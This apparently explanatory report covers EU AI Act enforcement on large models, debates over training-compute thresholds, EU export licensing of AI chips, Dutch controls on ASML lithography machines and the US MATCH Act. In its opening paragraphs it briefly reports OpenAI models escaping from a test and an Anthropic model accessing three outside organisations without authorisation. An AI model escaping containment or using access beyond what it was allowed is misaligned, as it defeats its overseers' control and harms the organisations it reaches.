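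In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI models had escaped from a test.

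*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also covers an open letter in which civil-society groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission had not announced any fine or withdrawal under the model rules by then.

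Four months is too short to conclude much from that. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Formal proceedings against a model provider would be a better early sign of how strict the AI Office intends to be.

### What the omnibus law changed

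While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the model rules, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). It mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

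The omnibus also gave providers of existing image, audio, video and text generators until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. It banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. It also made the AI Office responsible for supervising applications whose provider developed the underlying model, which adds to the work of its small staff.

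The law left the 10^25 threshold, the notification procedure and the start of enforcement unchanged. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Commission's powers over model providers took effect on schedule. The original Act already gave providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models on the market before 2 August 2025. This later date applies to Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, although its training compute is well above the threshold.

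### Does training compute still track capability?

The strongest evidence against compute thresholds came from Anthropic, which disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, attributed this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient indicator of ability, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and not only from more compute. He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some models were well below 10^26.

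According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after the main training run in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. So Anthropic did not reach the low figure by leaving that stage out. A commenter on the post points out that "most" still allows the company's largest models to exceed 10^26.

The disclosure weakens the case for California's threshold of 10^26 more than the case for the EU's 10^25. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 on its own could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic regards compute as a poor guide to ability, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the level the EU chose in 2024. It recommends this even though it expects the change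 to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

The figures also matter for the Commission's review of the threshold. Under the Act, systemic risk depends on how a model compares with the most advanced models. If leading developers used ever more compute, a fixed threshold would gradually cover models that were no longer near the frontier, which would be a reason to raise it. But raising it to 10^26 would remove most of Anthropic's 2026 models from the presumption. Lowering it would cover more of the efficient models, but also many unremarkable ones.

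The main argument for keeping a compute threshold is still that developers can calculate training compute before they have a finished model to test. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the number an initial threshold that should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with benchmarks.

Other measurements taken during training also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss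 than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The EU's measure at least counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, though it can't show how well the developer used it.

The gains from better algorithms also depend on compute more than the debate suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. To the extent that this holds, a developer with little compute cannot match a leading company's results just by copying its methods.

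Distillation is a harder problem for the threshold, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one and pass on some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning among the techniques that undermine the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but this adds little to the total. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Generating a trillion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. If the developer used those tokens to replace a trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's training tokens, that model's total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.1 × 10^24, still well below the threshold.

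The threshold is still useful for alerting the Commission to very large training runs, but a total below 10^25 is weak evidence that a model is safe. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but must first find it, because the provider has no duty to notify. The AI Office's capacity to test models therefore becomes more important as training becomes more efficient. The office also needs a way to check the compute totals that developers report. The signatories of November's open letter point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify compute use and test results independently.

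### What the Act does not cover

The AI Act regulates models and their providers but does not license chips or data centres. Under the Act, a company needs no permit and files no report to install 100,000 H100s in France and rent them out. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required owners of clusters that large to report them. The closest EU equivalent is the requirement that a provider's technical documentation state the computing resources and energy that went into a model. The AI Office therefore has information about the compute used for individual models but no register of who owns the chips.

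The Act also exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. A European government could therefore train a model solely for its own armed forces, using well over 10^25 operations, without notifying the Commission. If the provider also offers the same system for civilian use, the Act covers that use.

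## Does the EU restrict exports of AI chips?

Since 15 November 2025, exporters have needed a licence to send the fastest AI chips, or computers that contain them, out of the European Union. No earlier EU-wide rule dealt specifically with AI chips, although the UK had adopted its own version of the control in April 2024. Member states grant the licences, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on models. Almost every chip above the EU's limit also falls under American export law, so the control mostly adds a European licence to sales that already needed an American one.

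### Which chips need a licence

The control consists of two entries in Annex I to the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the list of items that need authorisation to leave the EU. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers integrated circuits with at least one digital processing unit and a TPP of 6,000 or more. Entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one of these circuits, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*.

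To find a chip's TPP, an exporter multiplies the chip's datasheet speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The exporter repeats this for each precision the chip supports and uses the highest result. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their values. The European Commission assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an exporter can't escape the limit by showing that a chip runs slower in practice.

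The TPP of Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre chip for graphics and for running trained models, depends on the precision used. The chip performs 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 5,792. At 8 bits it performs 733 trillion, for a TPP of 5,864, which is the value that counts because it is higher.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | EU limit of 6,000 (2025) | US limit of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
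| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | Below | Below |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | Below | Above |
| Nvidia L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | Below | Above |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | Above | Above |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 × 16 | at least 36,000 | Above | Above |

Exporting the A100 or L40S to China therefore requires an American licence, but not a European one under the 2025 entry. The H20 is below both limits, so the United States needed a separate measure to stop its sale in April 2025. The EU has no equivalent measure.

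The A100 is also the chip most affected by the mistake in the regulation's 16-bit example, which gives the limit as 300 trillion operations per second instead of 375 trillion. At 312 trillion, the A100 exceeds the limit in the example but not the one given by the formula. The 8-bit example in the same sentence, 750 trillion operations, is correct, and the A100 is below it. The formula should prevail because it defines TPP and the example only illustrates it, but a cautious exporter would ask the licensing authority first. The European Commission corrected errors in some other language versions in June 2026 but left the English text unchanged.

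Entry 4A507 controls computers based on the performance of their individual chips, not their combined performance. A server with one H100 therefore needs a licence, while a server with eight A100s does not, even though the A100s' combined TPP of 39,936 is about two and a half times that of the H100. The 2025 entry also has no performance density test, unlike the US rules.

Annex I already had entries on fast computing, but they suit AI poorly. One covers computers above 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, while AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A large AI server could exceed that limit, but the entry did not control AI chips in general. Another covers "neural network integrated circuits", a phrase much older than today's AI chips. The annex defines the related term "neural computers" as devices that mimic neurons in hardware,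 which describes an H100 poorly.

The new control also covers know-how, because an existing entry, 3E001, covers the technology required to develop or produce listed electronics. For example, a chip designer in Eindhoven would need a licence to email the plans for a chip with a TPP of 10,000 to a partner in Shenzhen. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

### Why the EU stopped waiting for consensus

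For decades the EU filled Annex I with items that larger international groups had agreed to control. The most important of these groups for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use items. It decides by consensus, so every member has a veto. Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

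Despite the veto, Wassenaar issued a revised list in December 2024, and the EU's 2025 update incorporates it. But members could not agree on controls for several emerging technologies, so some European governments introduced their own. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden as states that adopted national lists. These lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage, so a company with offices in two member states could need a licence to export a product from one but not the other.

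In January 2024 the Commission called for a way around the deadlock in a white paper, according to Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The Netherlands had restricted exports of ASML's chipmaking machines under American pressure, and Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes the common list as a way to keep member states from facing such demands alone. It quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who called the step "vital for the economic security of European companies". It also reports warnings that the EU should be careful with China, which can restrict exports of critical minerals.

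The Commission can amend Annex I by delegated act, but these amendments are meant to keep the list in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international groups. This was a legal obstacle for the chip entries, because no such group had agreed on them while Russia was blocking consensus. The member states resolved this on 23 May 2025 by informing the Commission that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", further commitments to control additional items.

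The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 September 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object. The Commission published it on 14 November, and it took effect the next day. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the international groups could not agree unanimously on the additional items, but EU member states had endorsed them.

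The codes of the new entries reflect this origin. In 3A501, the first digit stands for electronics and the letter A for equipment and components. The next digit normally identifies the international agreement behind a control: 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the Missile Technology Control Regime, 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and so on. The Commission used 5 for items without such an agreement, now known as the "500 series", which include AI chips, quantum computers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment. The Wassenaar entry for integrated circuits, 3A001.a, ends at item 14 and 3A501.a starts at item 15, which suggests that the drafters would have added the chip entry to 3A001.a if Wassenaar had agreed.

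According to Hogan Lovells, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič presented the change as a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *European Commission revises dual-use list*, on Mondaq, that the change also brings the EU closer to the United States, which had already introduced many of the same controls.

The method avoids Russia's veto, but the Commission relied on a commitment from every member state. If it needs the same commitment each time, a single EU government could hold up the next addition. A government with close commercial ties to China would then have a say in how far the chip controls extend. Agreement within the EU is still easier to reach than consensus among 42 states that include Russia.

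Member states also still have their own control lists. The Netherlands amended its measures on 24 November 2025, with effect from 15 November, because the EU list now covered some of the same items. But Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published a new collection of national lists in July 2026. Publication allows other member states to require licences for the items on those lists. A government can therefore still impose stricter controls than the EU's without waiting for the other 26 member states.

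### How a member state decides on a sale to China

Suppose a data-centre company in Frankfurt wants to sell 500 used H100s to a firm in Shenzhen. The sale needs a licence because the H100 exceeds the limit and Annex I covers used goods as well as new ones. The company applies to BAFA, the German licensing office, because it has its seat in Germany. It has to explain how the buyer will use the chips, normally with a signed statement from the buyer.

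The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the basic law on dual-use exports, contains no special test for China and no presumption of denial. BAFA, Germany's export control office, must consider the country's international commitments, any sanctions, and foreign and security policy. It also considers the intended use and the risk that the buyer will pass the chips on. These criteria leave much to national judgement. An authority that regards Chinese computing power as a military risk can refuse a sale on security grounds, while another may approve the same sale if the buyer looks like an ordinary cloud company.

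The regulation limits such differences through consultation. Before BAFA approves the sale, it must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one and, if so, consult that state. BAFA can still grant the licence, but must then explain its decision to the Commission and the other governments. This makes it harder for a company to take a rejected sale to a more lenient country, but the 27 authorities can still reach different decisions.

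The company would need permission from BIS as well as a German licence for this sale, because the H100s remain under US export law after they reach Frankfurt. BIS would start from a presumption of denial, because the easier US review for chips of this speed covers only exports from the United States.

A general export authorisation called EU001 lets companies send most items in Annex I to close partners without applying for each sale. These partners are Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. The company registers with its national authority and reports its exports. EU001 excludes some especially sensitive items, but the 2025 regulation did not add the AI chips to these exclusions.

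Exports to the rest of the world, including Taiwan, South Korea and India, need a licence. The EU's rule therefore covers more countries than the American rule of 2023, which applied to China and dozens of others. Licensing authorities will presumably approve most sales to friendly buyers, but they see every application and can look for signs that the chips will be sent on to China.

Companies can also move the chips freely between member states. A July 2026 European Commission document explains that only the most sensitive items, listed in Annex IV of the Dual-Use Regulation, need authorisation for transfers within the EU. The 2025 regulation replaced Annex I but did not change Annex IV.

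A chip below the limit can still need a licence if the exporter has reason to suspect a dangerous use. The Dual-Use Regulation covers unlisted items intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and some governments have tightened this rule. The Belgian regions of Flanders and Wallonia, for example, require authorisation once an exporter has grounds for suspicion (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). If a company in Antwerp suspects that its customer wants A100s for nuclear weapons research, it must apply for a licence even though the A100 is below the limit of 6,000. The rule depends on what the exporter knows, so it works poorly against a buyer that hides its purpose behind a trading company.

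### The update of November 2026

The Commission adopted its next revision of Annex I on 14 September 2026. The revision adds some advanced computing circuits and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*). It follows decisions that Wassenaar and two other groups took in 2025, but also contains controls that go beyond theirs (Bollhalder, 2026, *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste*). So the 500 series was not a one-off response to the deadlock.

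The update has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide by the export-control software maker AEB. AEB identifies the text as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 and says it was published on 19 November. That fits the usual timetable, because the Parliament and the Council's two-month period to object ended in mid-November.

AEB confirms that the Commission expanded the list of integrated circuits under 3A501, the heading that includes the AI chip control. Neither AEB nor The Brussels Times gives a performance limit for the new circuits. The phrase "one or more digital processing units" also appears in the 2025 entry, so the Commission may have changed that entry or added a closely related one. For example, it could have lowered the limit of 6,000 or introduced a density test like the American one.

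The distinction matters most for chips such as the A100 and the L40S, which the 2025 entry did not control. A company that classified them as uncontrolled in 2025 has to check them against the new annex before shipping them. Chips already above the 6,000 threshold, such as the H100, would remain controlled unless the Commission had loosened the entry, and neither account suggests that it did.

### What the control adds to American law

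Europe plays a small part in making AI chips. According to Taiwanese government figures, firms outside the United States, Taiwan and China held about 2% of the world chip design market in 2024. When Nvidia ships H100s from Taiwan to a customer in Asia, the chips never enter the EU and no European exporter is involved.

The EU's ordinary licence requirement covers exports from the EU itself, whatever the buyer's purpose. Its rules on brokers and transit extend its control only slightly further. A broker in Dublin who arranges a sale of H100s from Taiwan to China needs an EU licence only if the authorities have warned that the chips may serve weapons programmes or certain military uses, or if the broker knows this and the authorities then decide to require one. National authorities can stop chips in transit through Rotterdam on similar grounds.

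That leaves two main groups of sales. The first is chips that European companies have imported and want to resell, including used ones. This second-hand supply is likely to grow as data centres in Europe replace their H100s with newer models. The second is servers and supercomputers that European manufacturers build around American chips. Entry 4A507 covers these machines, so it may matter more in practice than the entry on the chips themselves.

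The US foreign direct product rule usually covers both groups already, because almost no one can make such a chip without American technology.

Even so, a second control has some value. The United States has changed its policy on sales to China several times since 2022, most recently by making H200 exports possible. European governments can now refuse exports from their own territory even if the United States would allow them. They can also enforce the rule with their own customs officers and courts, while BIS depends on local cooperation to stop a shipment in Hamburg. And if a European company does develop a leading AI chip, the control will already be in place.

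Enforcement of chip export controls could vary across the EU because each of the 27 member states sets its own penalties and decides how many staff to assign to investigations. For large AI models, by contrast, the AI Act defines the fines and makes a single office in Brussels the main regulator.

Šefčovič said on 30 November 2026 that the EU's export controls were "effective" and that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). He was responding to an American bill that could affect ASML, so his claim is weak evidence about the chip entry. BIS claims less for its own controls, admitting that they have not prevented all diversion to China.

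Licence data would be a better guide. The Dual-Use Regulation requires the Commission to report each year on refusals and on the number and value of authorisations. The chip entry applied for only the last six weeks of 2025, and its first full year has not yet ended, so annual totals can't yet show its effect. Even with a full year of data, a low number of refusals would be hard to interpret, because companies may not apply for a European licence if they expect BIS to refuse the American one.

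The Commission has also opened a consultation, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*, for an overall evaluation of the regulation. Exporters and governments can use it to say whether a common list is enough without common licensing decisions.

### Rented chips and finished models

The EU entries apply to chips, the machines that contain them and the know-how to make them. A Chinese company that rents computing time on H100s in France receives none of these, so the French operator does not need an EU export licence. The company could train a model there and download it. The AI Act would not stop this either, since it does not license data centres and covers the model only if the company offers it in the EU or uses it there in certain ways.

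The 2025 list also has no entry for the parameters of trained AI models. A European developer can send a trained model to a customer in China without a licence, unless another rule applies, such as sanctions or the controls on military uses. The United States now takes a similar position, because the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule removed a planned US control on parameters.

The two governments differ on rented chips. H100s in France remain under US export law, and the American rule of November 2026 applies to data centres worldwide. The French operator therefore needs a licence from BIS if it provides Chinese companies with more than about 760 H100s.

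## How do Dutch controls on chipmaking machines work?

Europe makes few AI chips, but chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce the most advanced ones. The Dutch government decides which of these machines ASML may export outside the EU. It has kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for a growing range of deep ultraviolet machines, which print less finely. A bill in the US Congress would apply American limits to European toolmakers if their governments don't adopt them.

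### What the machines do

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest pattern it can print depends mainly on the wavelength of its light:

R = k × λ / NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the production process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure.

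| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest R in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet, newest type | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm |

Immersion machines are the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture.

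A factory can get below 36 nanometres with an immersion machine by exposing the same layer several times with shifted patterns. This is slower and ruins more chips, but China's largest foundry, SMIC, used it to make an advanced Huawei phone chip in 2023. Each exposure has to line up with the one before, and engineers call the remaining error overlay. Machines with a smaller overlay are better suited to repeated exposures, so the Dutch rules sort deep ultraviolet machines by overlay.

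ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in deep ultraviolet machines but has no commercial rival in extreme ultraviolet. Extreme ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they make by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML spent about two decades developing the technology with specialist suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers. A competitor would have to reproduce that supply chain as well as the machine. ASML also develops light sources in San Diego, and such American parts and technology give the United States a legal basis for controlling a Dutch product.

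### From one lapsed licence to a national list

The EU's list of dual-use items already covered extreme ultraviolet machines, because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control lithography equipment with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. ASML therefore needed a licence from the Dutch government to sell one to China. The government granted a licence in 2018 but let it expire in mid-2019, after American officials urged it to stop the sale. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

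The same list did not cover immersion machines because its formula overstates the size of the smallest features they can print. The list covers equipment that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and it calculates that size by multiplying the light's wavelength by 0.35 and dividing by the lens's numerical aperture. For an immersion machine, this gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres, although the machine can print features below 40.

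The Dutch government closed this gap with a national rule, which it extended twice.

| In force | What the Dutch government added | Main machines affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, some deposition equipment, and protective films for extreme ultraviolet masks | ASML's NXT:2000i and later models |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion machines with an overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 2.4 nm | ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
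| 1 April 2025 | Certain measuring and inspection equipment | Tools that check wafers for errors during production |

Deposition equipment lays down thin films of material on the wafer. It brought a second Dutch company, ASM International, under the rule.

In November 2025 the EU moved some of these controls into the 500 series, its group of entries that are not based on an international agreement. The new entries include lithography, deposition and etching equipment. The Dutch rule remains in force for items that the EU list does not cover.

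ASML's sales to China rose while the Dutch government was tightening the rules. The amounts below are calculated from the Chinese share of machine sales in the company's annual results.

| Year | Share of machine sales going to China | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.2 billion |
| 2023 | 29% | €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €8.1 billion |

Part of the increase came from old orders that ASML could now fill, and Chinese factories also had reason to buy before the next restriction. Most of the machines were deep ultraviolet models that ASML could still sell, some under licence and others without one. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether the controls kept the best machines out of China, but they show that the controls never stopped ASML from selling there. The share has since fallen, and IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed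 until 2027* (2026) puts Chinese customers at about one-fifth of ASML's net revenue.

### Who decides on a licence

The Dutch government based the 2023 rule on Article 9 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted items on grounds of public security. The government must notify the European Commission but does not need its consent or that of other member states. The trade minister could therefore issue the rule without waiting for members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on the control.

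To sell an NXT:1980i machine to a factory in Shanghai, ASML must apply to the customs office in Groningen for an export licence, and the foreign ministry in The Hague decides. The rule applies to exports to any country outside the EU and does not mention China. The ministry considers the buyer and the likely use each time. It is more likely to approve a sale to a factory that makes simple chips for cars than to one that makes AI processors.

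Moving an item to the EU list leaves this decision with the Dutch government but widens the control to all 27 member states. If a chipmaker in Dresden sells a used machine to a Chinese buyer, the Dutch national rule does not apply, but the chipmaker needs a German licence under the EU list. The Dutch government can repeal its own rule whenever it likes, but it cannot take an item off the EU list without the other member states.

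### Servicing and spare parts

Lithography machines need regular calibration, new parts and software updates to stay accurate. Chinese factories keep the machines they already have under a ban on new sales, but a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what those machines can do, so servicing is the most contested part of the dispute with the United States.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring its citizens and residents to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips in China. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but its Dutch engineers could continue. A year later the United States exempted people working for companies headquartered in the Netherlands and certain other allied countries. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which must follow US law in full, regard ASML's greater freedom as an unfair advantage.

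EU law controls the parts and software an engineer brings more than the work itself. A spare part specially designed for a listed machine generally needs a licence, and software may need one too. But the EU list exempts the minimum know-how needed to install, run or repair a machine whose export a government has authorised. The Dual-Use Regulation restricts technical assistance itself only where it may serve weapons programmes or certain military uses. A Dutch engineer who recalibrates an authorised machine in Shanghai without supplying controlled parts may therefore need no licence.

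The American bill would remove that distinction. Its definition of servicing covers both remote and on-site work, including installation, repair, training, troubleshooting and passing on "industry best practices for maintenance".

### The terms of the MATCH Act

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 as the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. It gives allied governments a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they miss it, the United States must extend its own controls to their companies.

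Baumgartner softened several terms before the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill. The table compares the bill as introduced, U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with his replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| Term | As introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
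| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Applications to export to China | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at advanced Chinese factories | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, to be reviewed under a presumption of denial |
| Immersion machines | All, whatever their overlay | Those that match entries on the US control list |
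| Duration | 5 years | 5 years |

Under both versions, allies might have to refuse equipment for ordinary Chinese factories as well as advanced ones. The bill's "countrywide controls" apply anywhere in China to equipment that no Chinese company can make in high volume at comparable quality. Existing factories owned by non-Chinese companies, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt. The Dutch ministry can now approve an NXT:1980i for a Chinese maker of car chips, but under the bill as introduced, neither government could.

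The bill would apply to ASML's machines because of their American content. Ordinarily, a foreign product can be sent to China without an American licence if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value, though stricter rules already apply to some lithography machines. The bill would lower that limit to zero. It would also cover any foreign product containing a chip presumed to be made with American technology, software or equipment, which would include almost any modern machine.

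If an ally adopted equivalent controls, the United States may lift its own controls on that ally's companies. Under the substitute, Washington would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules, including through the way it handles licence applications. The Dutch government would still issue licences but would have little say over whether to grant them.

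AIP's bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the committee advanced the bill on 22 April and lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors. A Senate version also has supporters in both parties, including Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, according to U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026).

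Neither chamber has passed the bill as a standalone measure, and its supporters have tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress aims to approve before the end of 2026. IO+ reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and said it might slip to 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which has the Senate version, has backed other measures for the defence bill that would restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether he also supports the limits on allied toolmakers.

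### The American complaint and the European reply

The bill's supporters argue that China can buy from ASML or Japanese companies what American law stops American companies from selling. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement by an advocacy group, calls this the "allied gap". CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from a Washington think tank, describes the complaint as partly commercial, since the gap puts American producers at a disadvantage. The substitute supports this description, as it forbids the government to use the extension in a way that would "harm the technology leadership of United States companies" relative to companies from allied countries.

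The Dutch government had objected to the bill since at least June, when ministers went to Washington over it for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). It objected more strongly in November, when the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

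EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua relays a POLITICO report. Several of them raised it with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. After the meeting Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said there was "no leakage" and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The EU says it shares the American security goal, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), so the disagreement is mainly about method.

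The bill's American supporters object mainly to sales and servicing that European law allows, so the claim of "no leakage", meaning that no controlled machines reach China without permission, does not answer their complaint. A better defence would be that the permitted machines do not help China make advanced chips. SMIC's phone chip makes this defence hard to maintain for immersion machines, although the factory may have bought its machines before the Dutch rule existed. The European case is stronger for equipment that goes to makers of simple chips, where a countrywide ban would cost ASML sales for a smaller gain in security.

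### Dutch choice or American pressure?

The timing of the Dutch controls suggests American pressure. The Dutch government let the 2019 licence lapse after American lobbying. It announced its national rule in March 2023, five months after the first American chip controls and weeks after talks with the United States and Japan. Japan adopted matching controls that July. In January 2024 ASML disclosed that the government had withdrawn part of a licence for two newer immersion models just before the permitted shipping period ended. The April 2025 extension followed new American equipment controls in December 2024.

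Dutch ministers gave their own reasons for the controls. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, told parliament in March 2023 that the rule should keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve the Dutch lead in the field. Earlier that year she had said that two years of American pressure did not oblige the Netherlands to sign whatever the United States proposed. Her successor, Reinette Klever, also cited security when she extended the rule in 2024. These politicians had an interest in appearing independent, but the Dutch intelligence services had warned for years of Chinese efforts to obtain Dutch technology. The government has also acted on its own concerns elsewhere, notably by intervening in the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

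The 2024 extension served both motives. In October 2023 the United States had claimed the right to license exports of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to advanced Chinese factories, even if the machines contained only a trace of controlled American content. It made an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself. By adding the two models to its list, the Dutch government gave the United States a stricter rule and regained the power to decide on the licences.

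American pressure therefore best explains when the Netherlands acted and which machines it chose to control. The limits of the rules more clearly reflect Dutch choices, since the government kept case-by-case decisions, named no Chinese companies and left room for servicing. The MATCH Act would remove most of that discretion. Prime Minister Rob Jetten responded by announcing a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026), and Sjoerdsma planned talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December.

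## How does the UK combine voluntary testing with chip licensing?

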